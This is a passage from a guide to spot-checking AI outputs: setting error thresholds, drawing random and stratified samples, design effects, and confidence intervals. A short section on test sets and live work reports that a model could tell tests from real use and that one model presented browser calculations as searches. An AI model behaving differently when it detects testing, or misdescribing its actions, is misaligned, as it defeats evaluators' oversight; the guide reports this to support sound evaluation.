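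The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Standards and national authorities were not ready in time, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming technical standards to describe procedures and leave the choice of threshold to providers, and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the Act. They think a uniform threshold can't work across such different uses. Buyers can also omit a threshold, as Ontario did when it bought AI medical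 scribes without requiring a minimum accuracy score.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability for a system and the conditions in which it will operate before the system is tested. They take the idea from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Having an authority set the limit would stop a developer from choosing one that its own product happens to meet. The proposal doesn't necessarily conflict with the view that one threshold can't fit every use, because the authority could set different limits for different systems. But their test measures how often small random changes to an input make a classifier fail, so it wouldn't show how many AI-written summaries are wrong.

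### Where the cost argument falls short

Deming's rule assumed that the factory would test every finished product before it left, so a bad part cost money to repair but never reached a customer. AI errors often reach someone, and some of the harm can't be undone. An average cost of $200 makes sense for refunds that the company can correct next week. But if a missed safety warning leads to an injury, putting a price on the injury may only hide a decision that someone should make openly. AS 2315 allows for such cases by having auditors individually examine any item for which they judge that no sampling risk is justified.

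A second objection is that an average can hide harm to one group. In the earlier example of short and long complaints, the overall error rate of 1.5% is within the limit, but the rate for the 1,000 long complaints is 3.5%. If older customers tend to write the long ones, they bear most of the extra risk. Applying the cost rule to each group helps, because checking only the long complaints costs $4,000 and prevents $7,000 of harm. The AI Act's documentation rules similarly require providers to report accuracy for specific groups of people, but harm to a group that nobody thought to measure will still go unnoticed.

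The most serious objection seems to be that the person who sets the threshold often doesn't pay for the errors. If the customer bears $180 of the $200 loss from an error and the company counts only its own $20, it will set the limit at 20% instead of 2%. An outsider who sees only the final percentage can't tell whose losses were counted. Publishing the cost estimates would help, as would asking customers what an error costs them.

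People may also disagree about which errors to avoid. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, point out that lenders want to catch customers who won't repay, while reliable customers don't want to be refused by mistake. When they surveyed the German public, the average answers implied that among 1,000 people it was acceptable to miss one of 21 defaulters and wrongly flag 58 of the 979 others. The researchers found this puzzling, because nearly everyone in Germany is in the group that can only lose from a false alarm. This suggests that a public survey may not produce a threshold that protects its respondents.

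### Whether machines should make fewer errors than people

The Copenhagen team asked colleagues at a morning conference what error rate they would accept on knee osteoarthritis, first from people and then from AI. The 44 staff in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI. The researchers had excluded one person who would accept 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% and 8.4% and narrow the gap between them. Either way, the staff wanted AI to make fewer errors than people actually do, as earlier research had found human error rates of 10% to 14% on a similar task.

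A much larger study, a representative German survey of 3,086 people by Rebitschek and colleagues, found no such consistent gap. Respondents were randomly assigned to judge either algorithms or human experts in hiring, reoffending and health behaviour. They typically accepted error rates of only 5% to 7% from algorithms, although they expected 20% to 30%. They were somewhat stricter with algorithms in hiring, but not in every area. Respondents over 29 accepted one or two more errors per hundred from experts than from algorithms, while younger ones accepted about four more from algorithms. The results may differ because the Copenhagen staff answered both questions in a row, which invites a comparison, whereas each German respondent judged only one kind of adviser in these areas.

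The error rate people accept also seems to depend on what they compare the AI with. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2023) reports three studies with 4,566 participants in which consumers were reluctant to use self-driving cars unless they were extremely safe. One reason was that people tend to think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver doesn't impress them. Patients can't compare a medical AI with their own skill. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients cared much less about whether a person or an AI made the decision than about the error rate and whether someone checked the result.

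The kind of mistake matters as well. In the first experiment of *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants gave a flawless AI an average rating of 95.0. The rating fell to 66.2 when it missed people whom a human might also have missed, and to 53.0 when the misses seemed implausible.

In some cases, there are good reasons to be stricter with machines. Two women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* argued that one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while an AI could repeat the same mistake everywhere. Lenskjold and colleagues note that approved medical algorithms are usually locked, so they don't learn from their errors and give the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. Colleagues may also find strange mistakes harder to anticipate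 and catch.

A threshold can also be too strict. Suppose people get 3% of the complaint summaries wrong and an AI gets 2% wrong. If the company rejects the AI because it insists on 1%, it keeps 50 extra errors in every 5,000 summaries. Shariff and colleagues worry that extreme safety demands will delay self-driving cars that could save lives. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't necessarily need a lower error rate than people, and that even a slightly worse system might be worth having if it frees scarce radiologists for harder cases.

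It makes more sense to base the limit on how much harm a machine's errors do than to make it stricter simply because a machine did the work. If the same mistake will affect hundreds of customers before anyone notices, or if staff are less likely to catch it, the company should use a higher k2, which lowers the threshold. Then halving the threshold because an AI wrote the summaries would count the same harm twice.

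## Choosing which outputs to check

The 2% limit applies to all 5,000 complaint summaries, but the employee will read only 200 of them. How the employee chooses those 200 determines whether they are any guide to the other 4,800.

### Drawing a random sample

Contractors for Medicare, the US health insurance program, check a sample of a doctor's claims and use it to calculate how much money the doctor must pay back. Because the doctor may challenge the result, the rules for drawing the sample are strict. CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023), part of the manual for these contractors, requires records good enough for someone else to repeat the whole procedure. For the complaint summaries, the procedure could be:

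1. List every summary in the batch and give each one a number.
2. Write down how many summaries to check, which list they come from, and what the reviewer should do if a complaint won't open.
3. Wait until all 5,000 summaries exist, then have a computer draw 200 numbers at random.
4. Save the list, the 200 numbers, the name of the software and the seed, which is the starting value that makes the software produce the same draw again.

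The complaints to check are best chosen after the model has processed all of them. If the people running the model knew in advance which ones someone would check, they could take more care with those.

The result covers only the outputs on the list. CMS lets auditors leave out some claims, such as those already reviewed, but the estimate then applies only to the rest. If the company leaves out 300 summaries of Spanish complaints because the employee can't read Spanish, its estimate applies to the other 4,700 summaries, not all 5,000.

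The employee has to read all 200 summaries in the sample. Skipping a long, confusing complaint, or swapping it for an easier one, makes the sample less random. Suppose the employee checks 190 summaries, finds 3 errors and skips the other 10. The error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 1.5%, if those 10 are all correct, to 6.5%, if they are all wrong.

Every summary needs a known, nonzero chance of selection, but the chances don't have to be equal. CMS notes that unequal chances can make some designs more efficient. Taking every 25th summary from a random starting point also gives each one a known chance, but the sample can be unrepresentative if the list has a repeating pattern, such as a longer complaint at the start of every group of 25.

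### Samples that can't give an error rate

A *convenience sample* is a set of outputs chosen for checking because they are easy to get. The first ten summaries are a common choice, but they may all come from the same shop or day. They are also often the ones someone used to adjust the model's instructions, so the model may do unusually well on them.

Checking only the outputs that look risky overstates the batch's error rate. Suppose software flags 500 summaries as doubtful, and these contain 30 of the batch's 75 errors. The flagged summaries have an error rate of 6%, four times the rate for the whole batch. For this reason, Klie and colleagues recommend random sampling for estimating quality, although they note that several projects have used automatic error detection to find and fix mistakes with less effort.

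Outputs that a supplier submits are the least reliable, because the supplier can generate several versions and send the best one. A buyer can't rule this out when the supplier works out of sight, as AI scribe suppliers in Ontario did when they generated notes offline. It is safer for the buyer to choose the inputs, watch the system process them and draw the sample.

A sample can be useful without being random. For example, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024, in which 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. The researchers asked each physician to rate 10 draft notes on each of two days, which would have produced 620 ratings. Despite repeated reminders, they received 356, or 4.7% of all the notes.

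The physicians rated notes from their own visits, usually on the same day. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented information in 11.5%, and, in 9.3%, real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed. In 19 notes (5.3%), they rated at least one error as a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected it.

The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4% to 8.2% around that 5.3%, but it assumes a random sample. The rated notes weren't chosen at random, and we don't know how they differed from the rest. Physicians may have skipped the rating on busy days, when they also had less time to notice errors. Or they may have been more likely to rate a note that annoyed them. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that relying on volunteers, who responded unevenly, could have biased the results.

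*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate the lowest and highest error rates consistent with a set of checks, without any assumption about the unchecked outputs. The lowest is the rate if every unchecked output is right, and the highest is the rate if every one is wrong. If the physicians' ratings are correct, at least 19 of the 7,545 notes (0.25%) contained a serious error. If all 7,189 unrated notes contained one too, the share would be 95.5%. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range without guesswork would have required choosing the notes to rate at random.

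The ratings do show that serious errors occurred. One draft stated that a patient had diabetes when the patient didn't, and another added an instruction to start aspirin that wasn't part of the plan. This is enough to support the researchers' advice that clinicians should review every note carefully, but not a claim that 5.3% of the scribe's notes are dangerous.

The number of ratings per physician also depended little on how much each one used the scribe. The physicians produced between 10 and 809 notes each, but the median number of ratings was 11. If the heaviest user rated 11 notes, each rating would represent about 74 notes, compared with 4 for a physician who rated 11 of 44. An average that counts every rating equally doesn't account for this difference.

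### Sampling groups separately

*Stratified sampling* deals with such differences by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. The groups' results are then weighted by their sizes. For two groups with N₁ and N₂ outputs, out of N in total, and sample error rates p₁ and p₂, the estimate is

(N₁/N) × p₁ + (N₂/N) × p₂

Suppose the company divides the 5,000 summaries into 4,000 of short complaints and 1,000 of long ones, and checks 100 from each group:

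| Complaints | Share of the batch | Checked | Wrong | Error rate in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Long | 20% | 100 | 4 | 4% |

The estimated error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4%, or 1.6%. Someone who forgot the weights would divide 5 errors by 200 summaries, get 2.5%, and conclude that the batch was probably over the 2% limit.

The equal split gives a better estimate for the long complaints, but it doesn't make the overall estimate more precise. If the true error rates are 1% and 3.5%, as in the earlier example, a simple random sample of 200 would contain about 40 long complaints, and its estimate of their error rate would typically be off by 2.8 percentage points. Checking 100 long complaints reduces this to 1.7 points. The overall estimate will typically be off by about 0.86 points with the equal split, compared with 0.84 with the simple random sample.

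The same method lets a company check risky outputs more often without biasing the estimated error rate. Suppose it checks 100 of the 500 flagged summaries and 100 of the other 4,500. Each flagged summary in the sample represents 5 summaries, and each of the others represents 45. If the employee finds 6 errors among the flagged summaries and 1 among the others, the estimated number of errors in the batch is 6 × 5 + 1 × 45 = 75, or 1.5% of the 5,000 summaries.

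This estimate depends heavily on the group that the employee checked lightly. Without the one error among the ordinary summaries, the estimate would be 0.6%, and with one more error it would be 2.4%, which is over the limit. The company therefore shouldn't cut the checks on ordinary outputs too far. If it stops checking them, it has no estimate for 90% of the batch. Searching for the model's weakest categories can also be useful, but the errors found that way don't belong in this calculation.

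### Grouping outputs by the model's confidence

Many AI models will state how confident they are in an answer, which makes it easy to group answers by confidence. Choi and colleagues tested this on 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each model answered the questions and rated how likely each answer was to be right, from 1 to 100. They grouped the answers into confidence bands, merged any band with fewer than 25 answers into its neighbour, and drew random samples from each band. They repeated the draw 5,000 times at each of five audit budgets and compared the estimates with the true accuracy, which was 80.54% for GPT-5.5.

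With 200 checks, the typical error of the estimate depended on how the researchers divided them among the bands:

| Division of 200 checks | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Equal number from each band | 4.56 |
| In proportion to the size of each band | 2.46 |
| Ideal division, which requires knowing the answers | 2.41 |

By the standard formula, a simple random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points and would need about 250 checks to match the proportional design. Grouping by confidence reduces the number of checks needed by about a fifth. The equal split is much less precise than not grouping, and no more precise than a simple random sample of about 75. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were in one or two bands, so an equal split puts most of the checks in bands that hardly affect the total.

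The method doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. In a second test, with questions about images, all eight models were overconfident on average, and even the best, Claude Sonnet 5, was overconfident by about 10 points. The estimates still had little bias, because the confidence only decides which group an answer goes into, and people then check a random sample from each group. But the confidence has to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model reports 95% for everything, all its answers fall into one group, and the method becomes an ordinary random sample.

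Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, confirmed this using AI judges' scores of other models' outputs. Sorting the outputs into ten bands by score and sampling in proportion reduced the squared error by 7% to 38% in eight comparisons of human preferences. The reduction disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

Poor calibration does more damage when the scores also decide how many outputs to check in each band. One plausible rule is to check more outputs where the score is uncertain and fewer where it is close to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues tested this rule on 19 question-answering systems and found that its effect on squared error, compared with proportional sampling, ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the rule cut the checks in the top band from 25 to 5 because the scores there were close to 1,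 but people judged only 77% of those answers to be properly supported. When the researchers made the scores more overconfident, the error rose in 26 of 27 cases. They recommend proportional sampling as the starting point.

A company could instead check a small pilot sample to learn where the errors are, then use the results to assign the remaining checks. This makes the calculation harder because the pilot's results influence which outputs the company checks next. Choi and colleagues avoid bias by counting the pilot outputs as known and using the later sample to estimate only the rest. When Liu and colleagues simply pooled the two rounds for the question-answering systems, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

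The savings are probably smaller for work with few errors. GPT-5.5 got nearly one question in five wrong, so the bands could differ widely in accuracy. At an error rate of 1.5%, even a group with several times the average rate is mostly correct, so sampling each group in proportion to its size saves very little.

### Outputs that share the same errors

Errors often repeat across outputs that share a source, prompt or template, as they do across claims in one document. After finding one such error, a reviewer learns less from finding the next.

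Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*. If a reviewer checks *m* claims from each document, and *r* is the correlation between claims in the same document, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent claims that would provide the same information. If *r* is 0, an error in one claim doesn't make errors in other claims in the same document more likely. If *r* is 1, the claims in a document are either all right or all wrong.

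Suppose a reviewer checks 20 claims from each of 30 documents, and *r* is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 600 claims carry as much information as about 125 independent ones. The confidence interval should be about 2.2 times as wide as a calculation based on 600 would suggest, since the width grows with the square root of the design effect. Spreading the same 600 claims over more documents helps a lot:

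| Documents | Claims checked in each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 4.8 | 125 |
| 100 | 6 | 2.0 | 300 |
| 600 | 1 | 1.0 | 600 |

Checking more claims in the same 30 documents adds little. If the correlation between errors in the same document is 0.2, the effective sample size can't exceed 30/0.2, or 150, however many claims the reviewer checks. But opening a new document takes time, and once a reviewer has read the source, checking a few more claims against it takes little extra time. Checking a few claims from each of many documents is often a good compromise.

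The loss can be large in practice. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) took a collection of 946 documents with 3 to 197 sentences each and compared drawing about 1,000 sentences individually with drawing whole documents until they contained about that many. Drawing whole documents reduced the effective sample size by a factor of 1.6 to 3.1, depending on the cutoff being estimated.

Confidence intervals are too narrow when they ignore grouping in the sample, such as several texts by the same person. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average but did better on some people's writing than on others'. With only about three texts per person, a common method that treated the texts as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true value about 92% of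 the time. The number of people also matters. With 20 people and about 30 texts from each, one type of interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time after a correction for the effective sample size, and 94.7% after a further correction for the small number of people.

Templates cause the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses safety tests that generate many prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 290 independent ones.

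A simple random sample of 200 still gives a sound estimate of the error rate in the company's batch when summaries share templates, because the estimate covers only those 5,000 summaries and each had the same chance of selection. Shared templates matter if the company wants to predict how the model will do with new templates. If the whole batch came from four templates, the company has only four examples of how a template affects the model's accuracy, however many summaries it checked.

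### When a sample expires

A new model version, prompt or type of input creates a new population of outputs, which the old sample doesn't represent. If the company changes the prompt to fix refund errors and runs the batch again, it should draw a fresh sample. Checking the same 200 summaries again would make the error rate look too low, because the person who rewrote the prompt had seen the errors in them.

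Some changes are harder to notice than a new version number. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. Rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The largest changes tended to come with a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that users may behave differently after a product change, a world event or a change of season. For the complaint summaries, a product recall could suddenly bring in hundreds of injury reports. The company should record the model version, prompt and date for every summary, and check whether incoming complaints still resemble the ones it sampled.

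### Test sets and live work

Checking a model on prepared test questions is convenient, but the results may mislead if the model behaves differently when it appears to be in a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read records of its own work and decide whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from live conversations. It seemed to recognize the tests by obvious features, such as exam-style questions. These results show that the model had the information it needed to behave better in tests, but they don't prove that it did.

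Drawing the sample from finished live work reduces the problem. The model writes every summary before the computer chooses which to check, so it can't treat the chosen ones differently. The inputs also came from real customers.

A company has no live work from a new model to check before release, but it can approximate it by replaying old inputs. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of recent conversations and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for live ones. Across several releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble before.

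Replays can still give badly wrong estimates. In one behaviour, the model used a web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. Replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the live one. Sampling live work avoids those differences, but errors may already have reached customers by the time someone checks the sample. The company can prevent this by holding back the 5,000 summaries until the employee has read the 200.

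## How many outputs to check, and how to read the result

Whether a sample of 200 summaries is enough depends on what the company wants to conclude and how many errors turn up. The arithmetic is easiest when the sample contains no errors.

### When the sample contains no errors

If a share *p* of a very large batch is wrong, each randomly chosen output is correct with probability 1 − p, and *n* of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence limit is the error rate at which only 5% of samples would be clean:

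(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. For 200 clean outputs, it gives 1.5%, and the exact limit is 1.49%. For 20, it gives 15% instead of 13.9%, so it is slightly too cautious for small samples.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed, 95% confidence | Clean outputs needed, 99% confidence |
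|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These sizes are enough only if the sample has no errors. One error among 149 outputs raises the upper limit from 2% to about 3.1%.

Drug makers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, explains that regulators require the rule and that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. A trial of 300 patients can't rule out a rate just under 1%, even if the drug never causes that side effect.

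Software may print a higher limit for the same clean sample. A standard 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, uses this formula to put an upper limit on the rate at which two models disagree when a sample contains no disagreements. For 200 clean summaries, the upper end is 1.8% instead of 1.5%. The one-sided limit of 1.5% is right if the company only wants to know whether the error rate is too high, but the company should choose which limit to use before seeing the result.

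A company that reports several upper limits also needs larger samples. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) discusses software that reads financial documents, where an error in an amount, currency or identifier can be critical. If a company reports five upper limits and wants 95% confidence that all five hold, it can divide the 5% risk equally among them and use 99% confidence for each. Ruling out an error rate of 1% then takes 459 outputs with no errors instead of 299.

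### Three errors in 200

The employee found three errors, so the company needs a full interval around the estimate of 1.5%. There are three common ways to calculate one. In the formulas below, p̂ is the error rate in the sample and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

The textbook method, also called the normal or Wald interval, assumes that estimates from repeated samples follow a bell curve:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

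For 3 errors in 200, the formula gives 1.5% plus or minus 1.7 points, or −0.2% to 3.2%. An error rate can't be negative, so the bell curve is a poor fit here. With no errors the result is worse, because the interval is 0% to 0%, even though 200 clean summaries can't prove that the other 4,800 are error-free.

The Wilson interval contains every true rate *p* for which the observed 1.5% is within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. It calculates the standard error from *p* instead of from the sample, which leads to a quadratic equation with the solution

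[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives an interval of 0.5% to 4.3%. It extends further above 1.5% than below it because the true rate can be at most 1.5 percentage points lower but could be much higher.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper end is the rate at which 2.5% of samples would contain three errors or fewer:

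(1 − p)^200 + 200p(1 − p)^199 + 19,900p²(1 − p)^198 + 1,313,400p³(1 − p)^197 = 0.025

For three errors in a sample of 200 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 0.3% to 4.3%. The lower end is the error rate at which 2.5% of samples of that size would contain three or more errors. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 3, 198) gives the lower end and BETA.INV(0.975, 4, 197) gives the upper end.

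All three methods assume a random sample, independent errors and a reviewer who marks everything correctly. Their results also apply only to the unit the reviewer counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites Anthropic's published description of Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt and reported only how many prompts failed, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

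### Which interval to trust

A 95% method should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. If the true error rate in a large batch is 1.5%, the three methods perform very differently on samples of 200:

| Method | Interval for 3 errors | Interval for 0 errors | Share of samples in which the interval contains 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | −0.2% to 3.2% | 0% to 0% | 80% |
| Wilson | 0.5% to 4.3% | 0% to 1.9% | 97% |
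| Clopper-Pearson | 0.3% to 4.3% | 0% to 1.8% | 99% |

The textbook method does badly mainly because a sample with one error gives an interval that ends at 1.48%, just short of the true rate. If the true rate were 1.47%, the interval would contain it almost 95% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call this behaviour chaotic. They show that it is more persistent than people realise, and that the usual textbook advice about when the method is safe is unreliable.

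Tests of language models have the same problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3 to 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, were also too narrow. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones did well even with few questions. The simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so few corresponded to error rates as low as 1% or 2%. The textbook method will therefore be less reliable for most spot-checks than the 92.5% suggests.

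Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran similar simulations for tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no measure and strongly advises against the bootstrap. Good intervals would improve on current practice. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

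The Wilson interval can also be too narrow. In Anglin's calculations, its coverage fell to 89% in the worst case, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. It is also too optimistic near zero if a company uses only its upper end. The one-sided Wilson limit for 133 clean outputs is 2%, but at that error rate about 7% of such samples would be clean, rather than the intended 5%. The Clopper-Pearson limit is never too low in this way, but the interval is usually wider than necessary, so a company has to check more outputs to reach the same conclusion.

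Statisticians disagree about which of the better methods to use. For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian. For larger samples, they suggest the Agresti-Coull interval, which in effect adds about two errors and two correct outputs before applying the textbook formula. Klie and colleagues prefer an exact interval because they would rather check a few outputs too many. For the complaint summaries, the Wilson interval is fine for reporting the estimate, but the exact interval is safer if the company has to show that the batch meets the 2% limit.

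### Whether the batch meets the limit

The estimate of 1.5% is below the 2% limit, but the interval goes up to 4.3%. Even the more favourable one-sided upper bound is 3.8%, so the company hasn't shown that its summaries meet the limit.

The rule that follows is to accept the batch only if the upper confidence limit is no higher than the threshold. If the true rate is over the threshold, a batch will pass this test at most 5% of the time. With 200 checks and a limit of 2%, only a sample with no errors passes. A larger sample can contain some:

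| Errors in the sample | Smallest sample that shows a rate of 2% or less |
|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |
| 3 | 386 |

The company has to choose a row in advance, because adding outputs until the result passes would raise the risk above 5%.

Under this rule, the company rejects the batch unless the sample establishes that its error rate is below 2%. The company could instead accept the batch unless the *lower* limit is above 2%. It would then reject only if it found at least eight errors in 200. A sample with one to seven errors doesn't establish whether the error rate is above or below 2%, so the batch fails under the first rule and passes under the second.

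Reversing the burden of proof may make sense if the company wants to accuse a supplier of breaking a contract and has to prove it. It is a poor way to protect customers, because bad work is more likely to pass when the sample is small. If the employee read only 20 summaries and found two wrong, the error rate in the sample would be 10%, but the company still couldn't prove that the true rate was above 2%.

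Under the first rule, a batch that is only slightly better than the limit needs a large sample to have a good chance of passing. To have at least an 80% chance of showing that the error rate is below 2%, you need fewer than 400 checks if the true rate is 0.5%, about 1,000 if it is 1%, and about 4,400 if it is 1.5% and the batch is very large.

Repeating the employee's result in larger samples shows how slowly the interval shrinks:

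| Errors found | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 200 | 1.5% | 0.51% to 4.32% |
| 12 in 800 | 1.5% | 0.86% to 2.60% |
| 48 in 3,200 | 1.5% | 1.13% to 1.98% |

### Why size matters more than share

People often ask what percentage of the output they should check. This is usually the wrong question, because the precision of a random sample depends mostly on how many outputs are in it. The table compares checking 200 outputs with checking 4% of them, when the true error rate is 1.5%:

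| Outputs in the batch | Typical error of the estimate, 200 checked | Typical error of the estimate, 4% checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.77 points | 1.88 points (40 checks) |
| 5,000 | 0.84 points | 0.84 points (200 checks) |
| 50,000 | 0.86 points | 0.27 points (2,000 checks) |
| 500,000 | 0.86 points | 0.08 points (20,000 checks) |

A sample of 200 outputs estimates the error rate nearly as precisely for a batch of half a million as for a batch of 5,000. So checking 4% of every batch gives a very rough estimate for a small batch and probably wastes effort on a large one.

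The slight improvement in small batches comes from the *finite population correction*. The reviewer never reads the same output twice, so each check also reduces the number of outputs that nobody has seen. For a sample of *n* from a batch of *N*, the typical error shrinks by a factor of

√((N − n)/(N − 1))

For a sample of 200 from a batch of 5,000, the finite population correction is 0.98, which hardly changes the margin of error. Klie and colleagues give a common rule of thumb that you can ignore the correction when the sample is less than a tenth of the batch, but they advise against ignoring it for their own batches of about 1,000 labelled examples, where the sample is often several hundred.

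The correction matters when the company wants to clear a batch with a true error rate of 1.5%. This takes 4,400 checks for a very large batch, but about 2,350 for a batch of 5,000. In a batch of 300, 117 clean outputs are enough to rule out an error rate of 2%, compared with 149 in a very large batch.

Ignoring the correction can also make plans for testing a model less accurate. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, predicted how much precision a score loses when 100 maths problems are generated from fewer templates. Without the correction, the predictions were 13% to 21% too low. Qiu's baseline sample contained 40 of the 85 available templates at one difficulty level and 30 of 40 at another, so it was more precise than the simple formula assumes.

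The correction applies only to conclusions about the batch itself. For a prediction about next month's summaries, the company should use the uncorrected numbers.

### A Bayesian reading

A manager may want to know how likely it is that the error rate is below 2%. That takes a Bayesian calculation, and a convenient way to describe the belief held before the check, called the *prior*, is a Beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) prior counts as much as *a* wrong outputs and *b* correct ones. After *k* errors in *n* checks, the updated belief is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and its average is

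(a + k)/(a + b + n)

Bowyer and colleagues use a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With 3 errors in 200 outputs, the result is Beta(4, 198). This gives a 95% chance that the error rate is between 0.5% and 4.3%, almost the same as the Wilson interval, and a 57% chance that it is below 2%.

Other starting beliefs lead to different answers:

| Belief before the check | Prior | Average error rate after the check | Chance that the rate is below 2% |
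|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | Beta(1, 1) | 2.0% | 57% |
| Probably about 1% | Beta(2, 198) | 1.25% | 90% |
| Probably about 4% | Beta(4, 96) | 2.3% | 39% |

The first prior assigns only a 2% chance to an error rate below 2%, so it is less neutral than it looks. Few people who know the model would put the chance that low. If the company has checked earlier batches from the same model, it can base the prior on those results instead, giving them less weight if the prompt or the kind of complaint has changed.

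The company can also use the updated average directly in the break-even rule from earlier. An uncaught error costs $200, so leaving a summary unchecked costs an average of $3.96 under the first prior, $2.50 under the second and $4.67 under the third. A check costs $4. The company should therefore release the batch under the second prior and check every summary under the third, while under the first the two options cost almost the same. This calculation doesn't require 95% confidence, which makes it a better guide than the upper limit when errors cost the company money but do no other harm.

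A manager who wants to release the batch can choose an optimistic prior. Bowyer and colleagues warn that choosing a specific prior can be arbitrary and introduce bias, although good prior information makes the intervals narrower. Reporting the result under two or three priors, as in the table, shows readers how much it depends on the choice. The choice would matter much less with 48 errors in 3,200 checks, where the three priors would give averages between 1.47% and 1.58%.

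### Comparing two systems

Telling two systems apart usually takes far more checks than showing that one of them meets a limit. Suppose the company wants to know whether a new model with an error rate of 1% is really better than the current one at 2%. A common standard is an 80% chance, or *power*, of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists. The number of outputs to check from each system is about

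7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Here 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% risk with the 80% power.

| Error rates to tell apart | Outputs to check from each system |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 |

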